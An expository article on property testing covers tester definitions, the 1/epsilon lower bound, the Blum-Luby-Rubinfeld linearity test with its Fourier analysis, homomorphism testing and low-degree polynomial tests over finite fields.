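# Property testing and what few black-box queries can certify about a function

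## What a tester is given and what its verdict means

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies what a randomised procedure can learn about a very large object, usually a function, by looking at a small part of it. The procedure must distinguish functions that have some property, such as being linear, from those that differ from every function with that property on a noticeable share of inputs. Because it does not have to classify functions that fall between these two cases, the number of values it must look up often does not grow with the size of the object.

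Property testing grew out of program checking. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld wanted to check programs that compute numerical functions without comparing them with a second, trusted program. They tested relations that must hold among the correct function's values, and their best-known result is a three-query test of linearity. Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan generalised this approach in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996). A robust characterisation is a list of conditions, each on a few values of the function, such that any function far from the property violates at least a fixed fraction rho of them. A tester that checks 2/rho conditions at random will therefore accept a far function with probability below 14%. In 1998, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron's *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* extended the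 definition beyond algebra to graphs and connected it to the theory of machine learning.

### The table and the distance

The tester is given a function f that takes n bits and, in the basic case, returns one bit. One can picture f as a table with N = 2^n entries, one for each input. At n = 30 the table has about a billion entries, and at n = 100 it has about 1.3 × 10^30, too many to read. The tester has only query access, also called black-box access, which means it can choose an input x and receive f(x) but cannot inspect how f is computed.

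A property is a set of functions. The distance between two functions is the share of inputs on which they disagree, and the distance from a function f to a property is the smallest share of inputs on which one would have to change f's value to give it the property. If that distance is at least epsilon, f is epsilon-far from the property. For example, a function has the majority property when it equals 1 on more than half of its inputs, so a function that equals 1 on 45% of its inputs is about 5% away from the property.

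Deciding exactly whether a function has a property can require reading much of its table. If a function has the property but loses it when one randomly placed entry is changed, a tester with q queries hits that entry with probability at most q/N. At n = 100, a billion queries give it less than one chance in 10^21. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, shows for majority that a tester needs at least N/3 queries to tell a table with exactly half ones from a table with one more. Property testing avoids this problem by not requiring a correct answer for functions that lack the property but are close to having it.

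### The definition

A tester for a property receives n, epsilon and query access to f. It tosses coins, makes its queries and outputs "accept" or "reject", subject to two conditions:

- if f has the property, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if f is epsilon-far from the property, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

Both conditions must hold for every f, however awkward, and the probabilities refer only to the tester's own coins. If f lacks the property but is less than epsilon away from it, any answer will do. (A tolerant tester faces a harder demand, since it must also accept functions that are merely close.)

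The tester's random coin tosses are essential. Suppose a tester for majority tosses no coins and reads less than half of the table, and every answer is 0. The unseen entries might all be 1, in which case f has the property, so the tester has to accept. But then it also accepts the all-zero function, which is as far from majority as a function can be.

The figure 2/3 is a convention, and any constant above 1/2 would work. Running the tester repeatedly with fresh randomness and taking the majority verdict makes an error less likely. Ron (2008) states in *Property Testing* that reducing the error probability to delta increases the number of queries by a factor of log(1/delta). For example, 249 runs are enough to reduce the error probability from one in three to below one in a million.

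A tester has one-sided error if it never rejects a function that has the property. It can reject only when the answers it has received prove that the function lacks the property. For example, when the tester of Goldreich and colleagues for k-colourable graphs rejects a graph, it outputs a small subgraph that has no k-colouring. A one-sided tester also needs fewer repetitions to reduce its error, because a single rejection is conclusive, and 13 runs take the error below one in a million. But for some properties, one-sided error requires many more queries. A one-sided tester for majority has to read about half of the table, because until then the unread entries could still contain enough 1s to form a majority. If the tester may err in both directions, which is called two-sided error, a number of queries that depends only on epsilon is enough.

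Testers also differ in how they choose their queries. A non-adaptive tester fixes all of them before it receives any answers, while an adaptive one can base each query on earlier answers. If f returns single bits, 2^q − 1 non-adaptive queries can always replace q adaptive ones, because they are enough to cover every query the adaptive tester might have made. Replacing ten adaptive queries therefore takes at most 1,023 non-adaptive ones. According to *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), neither adaptivity nor two-sided error reduces the number of queries needed in many problems, though there are exceptions.

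The query complexity of a property is the number of queries that the best tester needs on the worst function. It does not measure running time.

### Two budgets

Suppose first that a single query can expose a fault. The simplest example is the property that contains only the all-zero function, where every 1 is a fault. Another is a program whose outputs can be checked individually against a specification. If the faults cover a fraction epsilon of the inputs, m random queries miss all of them with probability (1 − epsilon)^m. Catching a 1% fault with 95% confidence requires 0.99^m ≤ 0.05, and the smallest such m is 299. At this confidence, the number of queries needed is roughly 3/epsilon, so a fault on one input in a thousand takes about 3,000. This number doesn't depend on N, so 299 queries are enough for a 1% fault whether the table has a million entries or 10^30.

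Estimating a rate takes more queries. Suppose the goal is to estimate p, the share of inputs on which f is 1, to within g. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, the share in a random sample of m inputs misses p by g or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mg²). A sample of m = ln(40)/(2g²) inputs is therefore enough for 95% confidence, which is about 4,600 for g = 0.02 and about 18,400 for g = 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality somewhat overstates the sample size needed. The normal approximation that pollsters use gives about 2,400 for g = 0.02 when p is near one half, but this number also grows as 1/g².

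The square comes from sampling noise, which shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving the noise takes four times as many queries. A search for faults avoids this noise because a sample from a faultless function always contains zero faults, so the tester can reject as soon as it finds one.

Majority can be tested within the second budget. Goldreich's tester samples on the order of 1/epsilon² random entries and accepts if the share of ones exceeds (1 − epsilon)/2, which is halfway between the 1/2 of a bare majority and the 1/2 − epsilon that an epsilon-far function can have at most. The same method works for any property that depends only on how many entries are 1.

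Most properties that people want to test depend on where the ones are, so the choice of queries matters. Call a table sorted if all its 0s come before all its 1s. The share of ones doesn't show whether a table is sorted, but Goldreich gives a one-sided tester that uses on the order of 1/epsilon queries. It reads 2/epsilon evenly spaced entries, then some random ones, and rejects if it has found a 1 earlier in the table than a 0. If the evenly spaced entries are in order, the change from 0 to 1 must fall in a single gap between two of them, which covers at most epsilon/2 of the table. In an epsilon-far table, at least another epsilon/2 of the entries must then be wrong outside the gap, since otherwise rewriting less than a fraction epsilon of the table would sort it. Random queries soon hit one of these wrong entries. For epsilon = 1%, the tester makes 200 evenly spaced queries and 220 random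 ones, however long the table is.

### No tester beats 1/epsilon

Fischer (2024) proved in *A basic lower bound for property testing* that testing any non-trivial property takes at least on the order of 1/epsilon queries, however they are chosen. A property is non-trivial if at least one function has it and at least one function is some constant distance alpha away from it. People in the field had long assumed this bound, but Fischer knew of no published proof that covered every such property.

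The proof uses only elementary probability. Let U be a function at distance alpha from the property, and let V be the nearest function that has it. The two disagree on alpha·N entries. Copying U's values into V on any epsilon·N of those entries gives a hybrid at distance exactly epsilon from the property. The distance is at most epsilon because the hybrid differs from V on only epsilon·N entries. If it were smaller, U would be nearer to the property than alpha, contradicting the choice of U. So a tester must accept V and reject every such hybrid, each with probability at least 2/3.

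Only a query to a copied entry can tell a hybrid from V. Given a tester that makes q queries, we copy the epsilon·N entries that it is least likely to query when run on V. By averaging, the probability that it queries any of them is at most q·epsilon/alpha. Until it does, it receives the same answers from the hybrid as from V, so adaptivity does not help. The tester must accept V with probability at least 2/3 and the hybrid with probability at most 1/3, so q·epsilon/alpha ≥ 1/3, or q ≥ alpha/(3·epsilon).

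With alpha = 1/2 and epsilon = 1%, the bound is only 17 queries, but for every non-trivial property it rises tenfold when epsilon shrinks tenfold.

Some condition on the property is unavoidable. For example, every function is at most one entry away from the set of functions with an even number of ones in their table. When epsilon exceeds 1/N, a tester can therefore accept without making any queries, although an exact decision would require reading all N entries. Bshouty and Goldreich excluded such cases in their note *On properties that are non-trivial to test* (2024, first posted in 2022) by requiring that the property contain only a tiny fraction of all functions. They now describe Fischer's result as stronger.

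For some quite rich properties, the bound can be attained up to a constant factor. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) gives a tester for k-juntas, functions whose value depends on at most k of their inputs, that uses on the order of k·2^k + 1/epsilon queries. For k = 5 the first term is 160, so the 1/epsilon term dominates once epsilon is well below 1/160.

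### Learning the function first

A blunt way to test almost any property is to find out what f is. The tester starts with the s functions that have the property as candidates, queries f at random inputs, crosses off every candidate that disagrees with an answer, and accepts if any candidate is left. If f has the property, f itself is never crossed off, so the error is one-sided. If f is epsilon-far, each candidate disagrees with it on at least an epsilon fraction of inputs, and so agrees with all m answers with probability at most (1 − epsilon)^m. By a union bound over the s candidates, the probability that any remains is below 1/3 once m exceeds ln(3s)/epsilon. *Quantum Property Testing* gives this bound, of order (log s)/epsilon, as a general observation.

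This method is the baseline that a tester should beat. The number of queries it needs depends on the size of the class. A linear function on n bits is the XOR of some subset of them, so there are 2^n linear functions, and at n = 100 and epsilon = 1% the method takes about 7,000 queries. That is feasible, but the number grows in proportion to n, whereas the repeated three-query test takes the same number of queries for every n. For monotone functions, whose value never drops when an input bit changes from 0 to 1, the baseline is infeasible. There are at least 2^(N/n) of them, and at n = 100 the base-2 logarithm of that count is above 10^28.

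Even for linear functions, the method as described has to check 2^100 candidates, which no computer can do. A tester that needs few queries may therefore still need an infeasible amount of time. For example, a tester with unlimited time could distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one in few queries, but no efficient tester can.

A good learning algorithm can replace the search through candidates. Goldreich and colleagues run the learner to accuracy epsilon/2 to get a hypothesis h, then compare h with f on fresh random inputs. They accept if the measured disagreement is below 3·epsilon/4. In Ron's version of the proof, 72/epsilon fresh inputs are enough for the comparison. The learner has to be proper, meaning that h must itself have the property. Otherwise h could closely match an f that is epsilon-far from the property, and the tester would accept f. The restriction matters in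 practice because some classes are harder to test than to learn improperly, as Goldreich and colleagues show under a standard assumption about what computers can do in reasonable time.

### What "accept" asserts

"Reject" means that f lacks the property, and "accept" means that f is less than epsilon away from some function that has it. Both statements are true of a function in the gap, so either answer is correct.

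Either assertion may be wrong, with a probability of up to 1/3, or less if the test is repeated. An error bound of 1/3 means that the tester accepts an epsilon-far function at most a third of the time. The probability that an accepted function is epsilon-far can be higher, because it also depends on how common far functions were among those tested. Suppose that nine in ten of the functions submitted to a one-sided tester are epsilon-far and the rest have the property. Then up to three quarters of the functions it accepts may be far. If repetition cuts the error to 1%, the figure falls to about 8%. Ron compares property testing to hypothesis testing in statistics, with having the property as the null hypothesis and being epsilon-far as the alternative.

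An accepted function can still be wrong on many inputs. At n = 100, 1% of the table is more than 10^28 inputs, and the verdict doesn't show which ones are wrong. Distance counts all inputs equally, so if users of f need only a small set of inputs, f could be wrong on all of them and still pass.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of a graph that represents a design, where bipartite graphs are the good designs and each changed edge costs money. Their tester accepts every good design and will probably reject any that would be expensive to repair. It may accept a bad design that can be repaired cheaply later. A tester can also be run before a slow exact check, to reject inputs that are far from having the property.

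If f must never output 1, a function that outputs 1 on a single input is only 1/N away from satisfying the requirement. With epsilon set to 1/N, Fischer's bound comes to queries to a third of the table.

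## Testing whether a function is linear

A linear function on n bits is the XOR of some fixed set S of those bits. For S = {1, 3}, f(1011) = 1 + 1 = 0, because addition is modulo 2. Every linear function satisfies f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all inputs x and y, where x + y adds the two strings bit by bit without carrying. Conversely, any function f that satisfies all these equations is linear. Every input is a sum of inputs that contain a single 1, so the values of f on those n inputs determine all its other values, and f is an XOR of input bits.

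The test that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proposed checks one of these equations at random:

1. Draw x and y uniformly and independently from the N inputs.
2. Query f at x, at y and at x + y.
3. Reject if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y), and accept otherwise.

A linear function passes every round, so the error is one-sided. It is harder to show that a function which passes most rounds is close to linear. The argument above does not help, because it builds the linear function from f's values on n particular inputs, and f may be wrong on any of them. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved it with a different argument. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues later used Fourier analysis to give a shorter proof with a better constant in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*.

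### Fourier coefficients

In the proof, the outputs 0 and 1 are written as +1 and −1. Adding output bits then becomes multiplying signs, so a round passes when f(x)f(y) = f(x + y). For each set S of input bits, let χ_S be the linear function for S, also called the parity function of S, which is +1 if an even number of the bits in S are 1 and −1 otherwise.

The Fourier coefficient of f at S, written f̂(S), is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. The product is +1 where the two functions agree and −1 where they disagree, so

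f̂(S) = (share of agreement) − (share of disagreement) = 1 − 2·dist(f, χ_S).

A coefficient of 1 means that f equals χ_S, 0 means that the two agree on exactly half of the inputs, and −1 means that they disagree on every input. Each of the 2^n linear functions has one coefficient, and the largest belongs to the linear function nearest to f. If f is at distance delta from linearity, the largest coefficient is therefore 1 − 2·delta.

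The proof uses three facts:

- χ_S(x + y) = χ_S(x)χ_S(y), because χ_S is linear.
- Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(x) is 0 when S and T differ. When S = T it is 1.
- Every f is the sum of the terms f̂(S)χ_S over all S, because the 2^n parity functions form a basis for the functions on 2^n inputs.

The last two facts imply Parseval's identity, which says that the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The average of f(x)² is 1 because f(x)² is 1 at every input. Squaring the sum for f, multiplying it out and averaging leaves only the squares f̂(S)², so this average equals their sum.

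### Why the test works

The expression 1/2 + 1/2·f(x)f(y)f(x + y) equals 1 if the round passes and 0 if it fails. Its average over x and y is therefore the probability that the test accepts. Replacing each of the three factors by its sum over parity functions gives one term for every choice of sets S, T and U:

f̂(S)·f̂(T)·f̂(U) × the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(y)χ_U(x + y).

Since χ_U(x + y) = χ_U(x)χ_U(y), and x and y are independent, this average splits into the average of χ_S(x)χ_U(x) times the average of χ_T(y)χ_U(y). The first is 0 unless S = U and the second is 0 unless T = U. Only the terms with S = T = U survive, and so

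Pr[accept] = 1/2 + 1/2·Σ f̂(S)³.

Each cube is at most the largest coefficient times the corresponding square. The squares add up to 1, so the sum of the cubes is at most the largest coefficient, which is 1 − 2·delta. The test therefore accepts with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2·(1 − 2·delta) = 1 − delta, so it rejects a function at distance delta with probability at least delta.

### The majority of three bits

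The function that outputs the majority of three bits makes a good worked example. It agrees with the first bit on six of the eight inputs, all except 011 and 100, so its coefficient there is 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2. By symmetry the second and third bits also have coefficient 1/2. Majority agrees with the XOR of all three bits only on 000 and 111, which gives a coefficient of −1/2. The other four coefficients are 0. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, writes the result as a polynomial in inputs of ±1:

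majority = 1/2·x₁ + 1/2·x₂ + 1/2·x₃ − 1/2·x₁x₂x₃.

The squares add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1, as they must. The largest coefficient is 1/2, so the distance from linearity is 1/4. The cubes add up to 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4, so the test accepts with probability 5/8 and rejects with probability 3/8. In other words, 24 of the 64 pairs (x, y) fail the test. For example, majority is 0 on both x = 100 and y = 010 but 1 on their sum, 110.

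The probability that all ten rounds (30 queries) pass is (5/8)^10, or about 0.9%. The general bound guarantees only a 1/4 probability of rejection per round here, so 17 rounds would be needed to bring the bound on this probability below 1%.

### How often the test rejects

Counting faults explains why majority fails more often than the general bound requires. Let L be a linear function at distance delta from f, and call an input faulty if f differs from L there. Since L satisfies every equation, a round fails exactly when one or all three of x, y and x + y are faulty. Two faults cancel each other modulo 2. Any two of the three points are independent of each other, and from this Bellare and colleagues derive an exact formula:

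Pr[reject] = 3·delta − 6·delta² + 4s,

where s is the probability that all three points are faulty. Dropping the last term leaves the lower bound 3·delta − 6·delta², which they credit to earlier work by Bellare, Goldwasser, Lund and Russell. Majority meets this bound exactly. Measured against the first bit, its faulty inputs are 011 and 100. Adding any two of these, or one of them to itself, gives 111 or 000, and neither is faulty. So s = 0, and the formula gives 3/4 − 3/8 = 3/8.

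For small delta, the bound 3·delta − 6·delta² is almost three times the Fourier bound. One round of the test then detects an error about as often as comparing f with the closest linear function on three random inputs would, even though the tester doesn't know which function that is. The two bounds are equal at delta = 1/3, and above that the Fourier bound is better, since the other falls to 0 at delta = 1/2.

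In the range between these two, Bellare and colleagues needed a third, combinatorial argument. It shows that every function at distance 1/4 or more fails a round with probability at least 45/128, or about 35%. The table combines the three bounds.

| Distance from linearity | Probability of rejection in one round, at least | Rounds that catch the function with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 155 |
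| 10% | 24% | 17 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 10 |
| 31.25% | 35.2% | 11 |
| 45% | 45% | 8 |

Oddly, the guaranteed probability of failing the test falls as the function's distance from linear rises from 1/4 to 5/16. The bound can't be improved at 5/16, because Bellare and colleagues give functions at that distance that fail with probability exactly 45/128. Closer to 1/2, the exact minimum failure probability is still unknown. Kaufman, Litsyn and Xie proved in *Breaking the ε-Soundness Bound of the Linearity Test over GF(2)* that the Fourier bound is never tight there, but at distance 0.4 they improve it by only about one part in ten million.

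### Why the number of queries does not grow with n

None of these bounds depends on n. With epsilon = 1%, 37 rounds are enough to reject every epsilon-far function with probability at least 2/3. That takes 111 queries for any n, whereas crossing off candidates one by one takes about 7,000 at n = 100.

Ruling out candidates individually takes many queries because the tester has to gather enough evidence against each of the 2^n linear functions, whereas a single violated equation rules out all of them at once. A large number of linear functions that each agree with f a little also can't add up to a high pass rate. By Parseval's identity, at most 100 of them can have a coefficient of 0.1 or more, however large n is, and the pass rate depends on the cubes of the coefficients, so small ones contribute even less.

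The tester also learns less, finding out only that f is close to some linear function, not which one. O'Donnell (2021) notes that identifying the function takes at least n queries. Each answer is a single bit, and there are 2^n linear functions to tell apart. The tester's running time still grows with n, since it has to write down n-bit inputs. Ron gives a running time that is linear in n for testing and quadratic for learning.

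Adaptive queries, which depend on the answers to earlier ones, do not help in testing linearity. *Lower bounds for adaptive linearity tests* reports a theorem of Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova that turns any adaptive linearity test into a non-adaptive one with the same number of queries. The new test never rejects a linear function, and its chance of wrongly accepting exceeds the old test's by at most the old test's chance of wrongly rejecting.

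### Pass rates just above one half

A random function passes about half of all rounds. If f passes 52% of them, the cubes of its Fourier coefficients add up to 0.04, so at least one coefficient is 0.04 or larger, and some linear function agrees with f on at least 52% of inputs. *Gowers Uniformity, Influence of Variables, and PCPs* states the general result that a pass rate of 1/2 + gamma implies agreement of at least 1/2 + gamma with some linear function.

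Such an f may still be 48% away from linearity, and a tester that runs more than a few rounds will almost certainly reject it. But the correlation is real, because at n = 100 a random function has practically no chance of agreeing with any of the 2^100 linear functions on 52% of inputs. To detect the correlation, the tester must estimate the pass rate, which takes about 4,600 rounds for an accuracy of two percentage points.

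A low pass rate does not rule out correlation with a linear function, because negative coefficients can outweigh positive ones. The negation of three-bit majority passes only 3/8 of rounds, below the 1/2 expected from random answers, yet it agrees with the XOR of the three bits on 3/4 of inputs.

### How the test can mislead

An affine function is a linear function with a constant added. If the constant is 1, its two copies in f(x) + f(y) cancel, but one remains in f(x + y), so every round fails. Rejection is correct because the function is at distance exactly 1/2 from linearity, but it does not mean that the function lacks structure. Bellare and colleagues give a four-query test for affine functions that checks whether f(x) + f(y) + f(z) = f(x + y + z). Its acceptance probability is 1/2 plus half the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients, so their signs no longer matter. It rejects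 a function at distance delta from the nearest affine function with probability at least 2·delta·(1 − delta).

The proof also requires x and y to be uniform and independent. Suppose a broken random number generator always sets their last bit to 0. The last bit of x + y is then also 0, so the tester never queries the half of the table where the last bit is 1. A function that is linear on the queried half and random on the other half passes every round, even though it differs from the nearest linear function on about 25% of inputs.

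The third query must depend on the first two, because an independent random input would almost never be their sum. A tester that sees only random inputs needs a number of them that grows with n. This dependence makes the third query predictable, which matters if the table can change during the test. Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024), in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, study an adversary who may erase or alter t entries after each answer. Once the tester has queried x and y, the adversary can erase the entry at x + y. A tester that uses only triples of the form x, y, x + y needs on the order of t queries.

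The k-point test gets around this by adding up more points. It queries k − 1 random inputs and their sum, and because many different sums are possible, the adversary cannot spoil them all. Testers based on this idea need on the order of log t + 1/epsilon queries. For very large t, Arora and colleagues switch to random inputs, which no adversary can predict. They also show that no tester works once t exceeds 20·epsilon²·2^n. Longer sums help even without an adversary, since for small delta they raise the chance of catching a violation by a factor of about k.

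The most common mistake is running too few rounds. A function at distance 1% from linear can have about a 74% chance of passing ten rounds. Passing all ten rules out, at 95% confidence, only distances above about 11%.

### Other groups

The same test applies to functions between any two finite groups, which are sets with an operation that behaves like addition or multiplication. The counterpart of a linear function is a homomorphism, which satisfies f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, where + is each group's operation. The Fourier proof above relies on outputs of ±1, so it does not carry over directly, but the original argument does.

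In Ron's version for bits, each y provides an estimate f(x + y) − f(y) of what the value at x should be, and g(x) is the more common estimate. Let eta be the probability that a round fails. Wherever f and g differ, at least half of the estimates contradict f(x), so the distance between f and g is at most 2·eta. At every single x, moreover, at least a share 1 − 2·eta of the estimates agree with g(x). If eta is below 1/6, then for any a and b there is a y for which the estimates used for g(a), g(b) and g(a + b) are all correct, and these force g(a) + g(b) = g(a + b). So g is linear, and f is close to it. (Self-correction uses the same estimates.)

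For general groups, if the test rejects with probability below 2/9, the function's distance from some homomorphism is at most 3/2 times that probability. An example by Don Coppersmith shows that the 2/9 threshold cannot be raised. In it, f rounds each integer modulo m to the nearest multiple of 3, where m is a large multiple of 3. The rounding error is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the test rejects only if the errors on the two inputs it picks are both 1 or both −1, which has probability 2/9. Yet the nearest homomorphism differs from f on 2/3 of the inputs.

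*A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing* (2025) cites a more extreme case. For every r ≥ 3, some function from the integers modulo 3^r to the integers modulo 3^(r−1) passes 7/9 of rounds but agrees with each homomorphism on at most one input in 3^(r−1), which is one in 19,683 when r = 10. A function on bits that passed 7/9 of rounds would have to be within distance 2/9 of a linear function.

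Affine functions also cause trouble when an adversary alters the data between queries. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) studies this setting for groups and shows that the obvious extension of the k-point test fails. A homomorphism shifted by a constant s can pass every round of a test that adds up k values, because the sum of k copies of s equals s modulo k − 1.

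### Real-valued functions

The real numbers have no uniform distribution to draw from. If x and y come from the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, x + y is more spread out than either, so the three queries no longer have the same distribution and the proofs fail. Also, some pathological functions satisfy the equation everywhere without being a weighted sum of their inputs, so the testers certify linearity only for continuous functions.

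*Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (Fleming and Yoshida, 2019) gives a tester that needs on the order of (1/epsilon)·log(1/epsilon) queries, whatever n is. Distance is measured under an unknown distribution that the tester can sample. The tester computes corrected values of f in a small ball around the origin, where shifting a Gaussian random point by a vector in the ball changes its distribution very little, and extends them to the whole space by scaling. It then compares f with the corrected function at about 1/epsilon sampled points.

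Fleming and Yoshida used log(1/epsilon) queries for each corrected value so that all of them would probably be right. Arora and colleagues noticed that the tester can reject after finding just one point where f is wrong and the corrected value is right, so a constant number of queries per point is enough. This reduces the total to the order of 1/epsilon, which is optimal.

These testers assume that each query returns an exact real number, which no computer can do in general. In *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals*, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) allow a small error in every answer and test, among other properties, whether f is a linear function of at most k variables. They also measure how far f is from linear by the average size of the error instead of the share of wrong inputs. Adding 0.001 to a linear function makes it differ from the original on every input, but the average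 error is only 0.001. Under this measure, an enormous error in a tiny region can make f far from linear while almost no query lands there, so they have to assume a bound on how large f can get.

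## Testing whether a function is a low-degree polynomial

Linear functions are polynomials of degree 1, and the linearity test extends to higher degrees. The number of queries needed depends on the number system in which the polynomial takes its values. It grows roughly in proportion to the degree over a large number system, but over bits it doubles with each additional degree, and no tester can avoid this doubling.

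These number systems are finite fields, in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The integers modulo a prime q form a field with q elements, and bits are the case q = 2. Other fields have a size that is a higher power of a prime, such as 4 or 256. A function of m variables over a field with q elements has a table of q^m entries. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repetitions, so x²y + 5x has degree 3.

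### Degree on a line

A line consists of the q points x + th, where x is a starting point, h is a direction and t runs through the field. On a line, the i-th variable becomes x_i + t·h_i, and a product of at most d such expressions is a polynomial in t of degree at most d. For example, on the line (1 + t, 2 + 3t), the polynomial xy becomes 2 + 5t + 3t². The degree can't rise, but it can fall, as it does on the line (t, 0), where xy is always 0.

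The converse also holds if the field is large enough. Goldreich (2016) proves in *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests* that when q is a prime above 2d, a function whose degree is at most d on every line has total degree at most d. Checking only a few directions isn't enough, since xy has degree at most 1 on every horizontal and vertical line but total degree 2.

### The test on d + 2 points

Any d + 1 values fit a polynomial of degree d in one variable, just as any two points fit a straight line. A tester therefore needs at least d + 2 points on a line to find a violation. The test in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* uses exactly that many:

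1. Draw a starting point x and a direction h uniformly at random.
2. Query f at x, x + h, x + 2h and so on up to x + (d + 1)h.
3. Accept if a single polynomial of degree at most d fits all d + 2 values, and reject otherwise.

Step 3 needs only subtraction. Taking the differences between neighbouring values of a polynomial lowers its degree by one, so d + 1 rounds reduce the values of a degree-d polynomial to 0. For d = 2 and the values 0, 1, 4, 9, the first differences are 1, 3, 5, the second are 2, 2, and the third is 0, so the test accepts. If the third value is 5 instead of 4, the first differences are 1, 4, 4, the second are 3, 0, and the third is −3, so the test rejects.

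The third difference is −f(x) + 3f(x + h) − 3f(x + 2h) + f(x + 3h). For general d, the weights are the binomial coefficients of d + 1 with alternating signs. None of them is 0 modulo a prime above d + 1, so a single wrong value among the d + 2 always leads to rejection. Two wrong values can cancel, as in the list 0, 2, 5, 9, which differs from the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 in two places but passes because another quadratic fits it.

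The test has one-sided error, meaning it always accepts a polynomial of degree at most d. Goldreich proves that each round rejects a function at distance delta from these polynomials with probability at least half the smaller of delta and 1/(d + 2)². With d = 2 and epsilon = 1%, 220 rounds (880 queries) are enough, however many variables there are.

The proof follows the majority argument for linear functions. Each line through x gives an estimate of f(x), extrapolated from the next d + 1 points on the line, and g(x) is the most common estimate. The main step shows that the estimates from two random directions h and k usually agree. It uses the grid of points x + ih + jk, with i and j running from 0 to d + 1. The first estimate is a weighted sum of values along one edge of the grid. If the lines that cross the grid from that edge all pass the test, we can replace each value by a weighted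 sum along its line, which turns the estimate into a weighted sum over the inner points. The second estimate turns into the same sum if the lines that cross from its edge also pass. The argument uses 2(d + 1) lines, so if a round fails with probability eta, the two estimates disagree with probability at most 2(d + 1)·eta. An argument on a second grid shows that g is a polynomial of degree at most d when eta is below 1/(2(d + 2)²).

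Friedl and Sudan later removed most of the dependence on d. Their tester queries d + 1 evenly spaced points and then one random point on the same line. It rejects with probability at least delta/2 or 0.124, whichever is smaller, if q is at least a constant multiple of d.

The spacing in the original test has to be random. Suppose f has one variable, q = 10,007, and f is 0 on the first half of the field and 1 on the second. It differs from every quadratic on at least about half of its inputs. But if the tester always uses neighbouring points, only the six runs of four points that straddle a change in f's value fail, so a round rejects with probability 0.06%. A function that passes on all runs of neighbours does have degree at most 2, so the neighbour test characterises quadratics correctly, but the characterisation isn't robust.

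### Polynomials over bits

A line over the two-element field has only two points, so the line test never rejects there. Since x² = x when x is a bit, a polynomial over this field is an XOR of ANDs, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest AND. Every function on n bits is a polynomial of degree at most n. The tables of all polynomials of degree at most d form the Reed-Muller code, an error-correcting code in which any two distinct tables differ in at least a 2^−d fraction of their entries.

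To test for degree d, the tester draws a random point x and d + 1 independent directions. For every subset of the directions, it queries f at x plus the sum of that subset, and it rejects if the XOR of the 2^(d+1) answers is 1. These points form an affine subspace of dimension d + 1. For d = 1, this is the four-query test for affine functions. In *Testing Low-Degree Polynomials*, Alon, Kaufman and colleagues proposed a version that fixes x = 0 and tests for polynomials without a constant term. For d = 1, their version is the linearity test.

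The test takes differences again. The derivative of f in direction a is f(x + a) + f(x), which has lower degree than f. For the AND of two bits, it is a₂x₁ + a₁x₂ + a₁a₂, which is affine in x. Taking d + 1 derivatives reduces any polynomial of degree d to zero. The AND of three bits has degree 3, and the nearest quadratic is at distance 1/8. For large n, the degree-2 test rejects it with probability 21/64, or about 33%, which is the probability that a random 3 × 3 matrix of bits is invertible.

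Alon and colleagues proved that a round rejects with probability at least on the order of delta/(d·2^d), which leads to a total of about d·4^d/epsilon queries. In *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes* (2009), Bhattacharyya, Kopparty and colleagues raised this lower bound to 2^d·delta or a fixed constant, whichever is smaller, which reduces the total to the order of 2^d + 1/epsilon. Ignoring constant factors, at d = 10 and epsilon = 1% the total falls from about a billion queries to 1,100.

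The test could not do much better. If a polynomial's table is wrong at a random fraction delta of inputs, a round queries a wrong entry with probability at most 2^(d+1)·delta. When delta is far below 2^−d, a round rarely queries two wrong entries, and a single one flips the XOR, so the test rejects almost every time it queries a wrong entry. The proof by Bhattacharyya and colleagues uses induction on n instead of majority votes. In the hard case, f is close to a polynomial on each of several hyperplanes (subspaces with one dimension fewer). They combine these polynomials into one and show that it is close to f.

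The factor 2^d is unavoidable. Alon and colleagues use the fact from coding theory that the values of a random polynomial of degree at most d, on any 2^(d+1) − 1 inputs, are distributed exactly like independent coin tosses. A random function gives the same distribution of answers, but when d is small compared with n, it is almost certainly far from every such polynomial. No tester can therefore tell the two apart with fewer than 2^(d+1) queries, which is about two million for d = 20 and two billion for d = 30.

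For small d, the test still needs far fewer queries than learning the function. A polynomial of degree 3 on 100 bits has 166,751 possible terms, and learning it by eliminating candidates would take about 11.6 million queries at epsilon = 1%, while one round of the test takes 16.

### Fields of intermediate size

In a field with q elements, x^q = x, so no variable needs a power above q − 1. Every function on a line therefore has degree at most q − 1, and a line test for degree at most d can't reject anything if d ≥ q − 1. On a subspace of dimension t, the degree can reach t(q − 1). For prime q, the tester uses the smallest t for which t(q − 1) exceeds d. With q = 5 and d = 10, t is 3, and each round queries all 5^3 = 125 points of the subspace.

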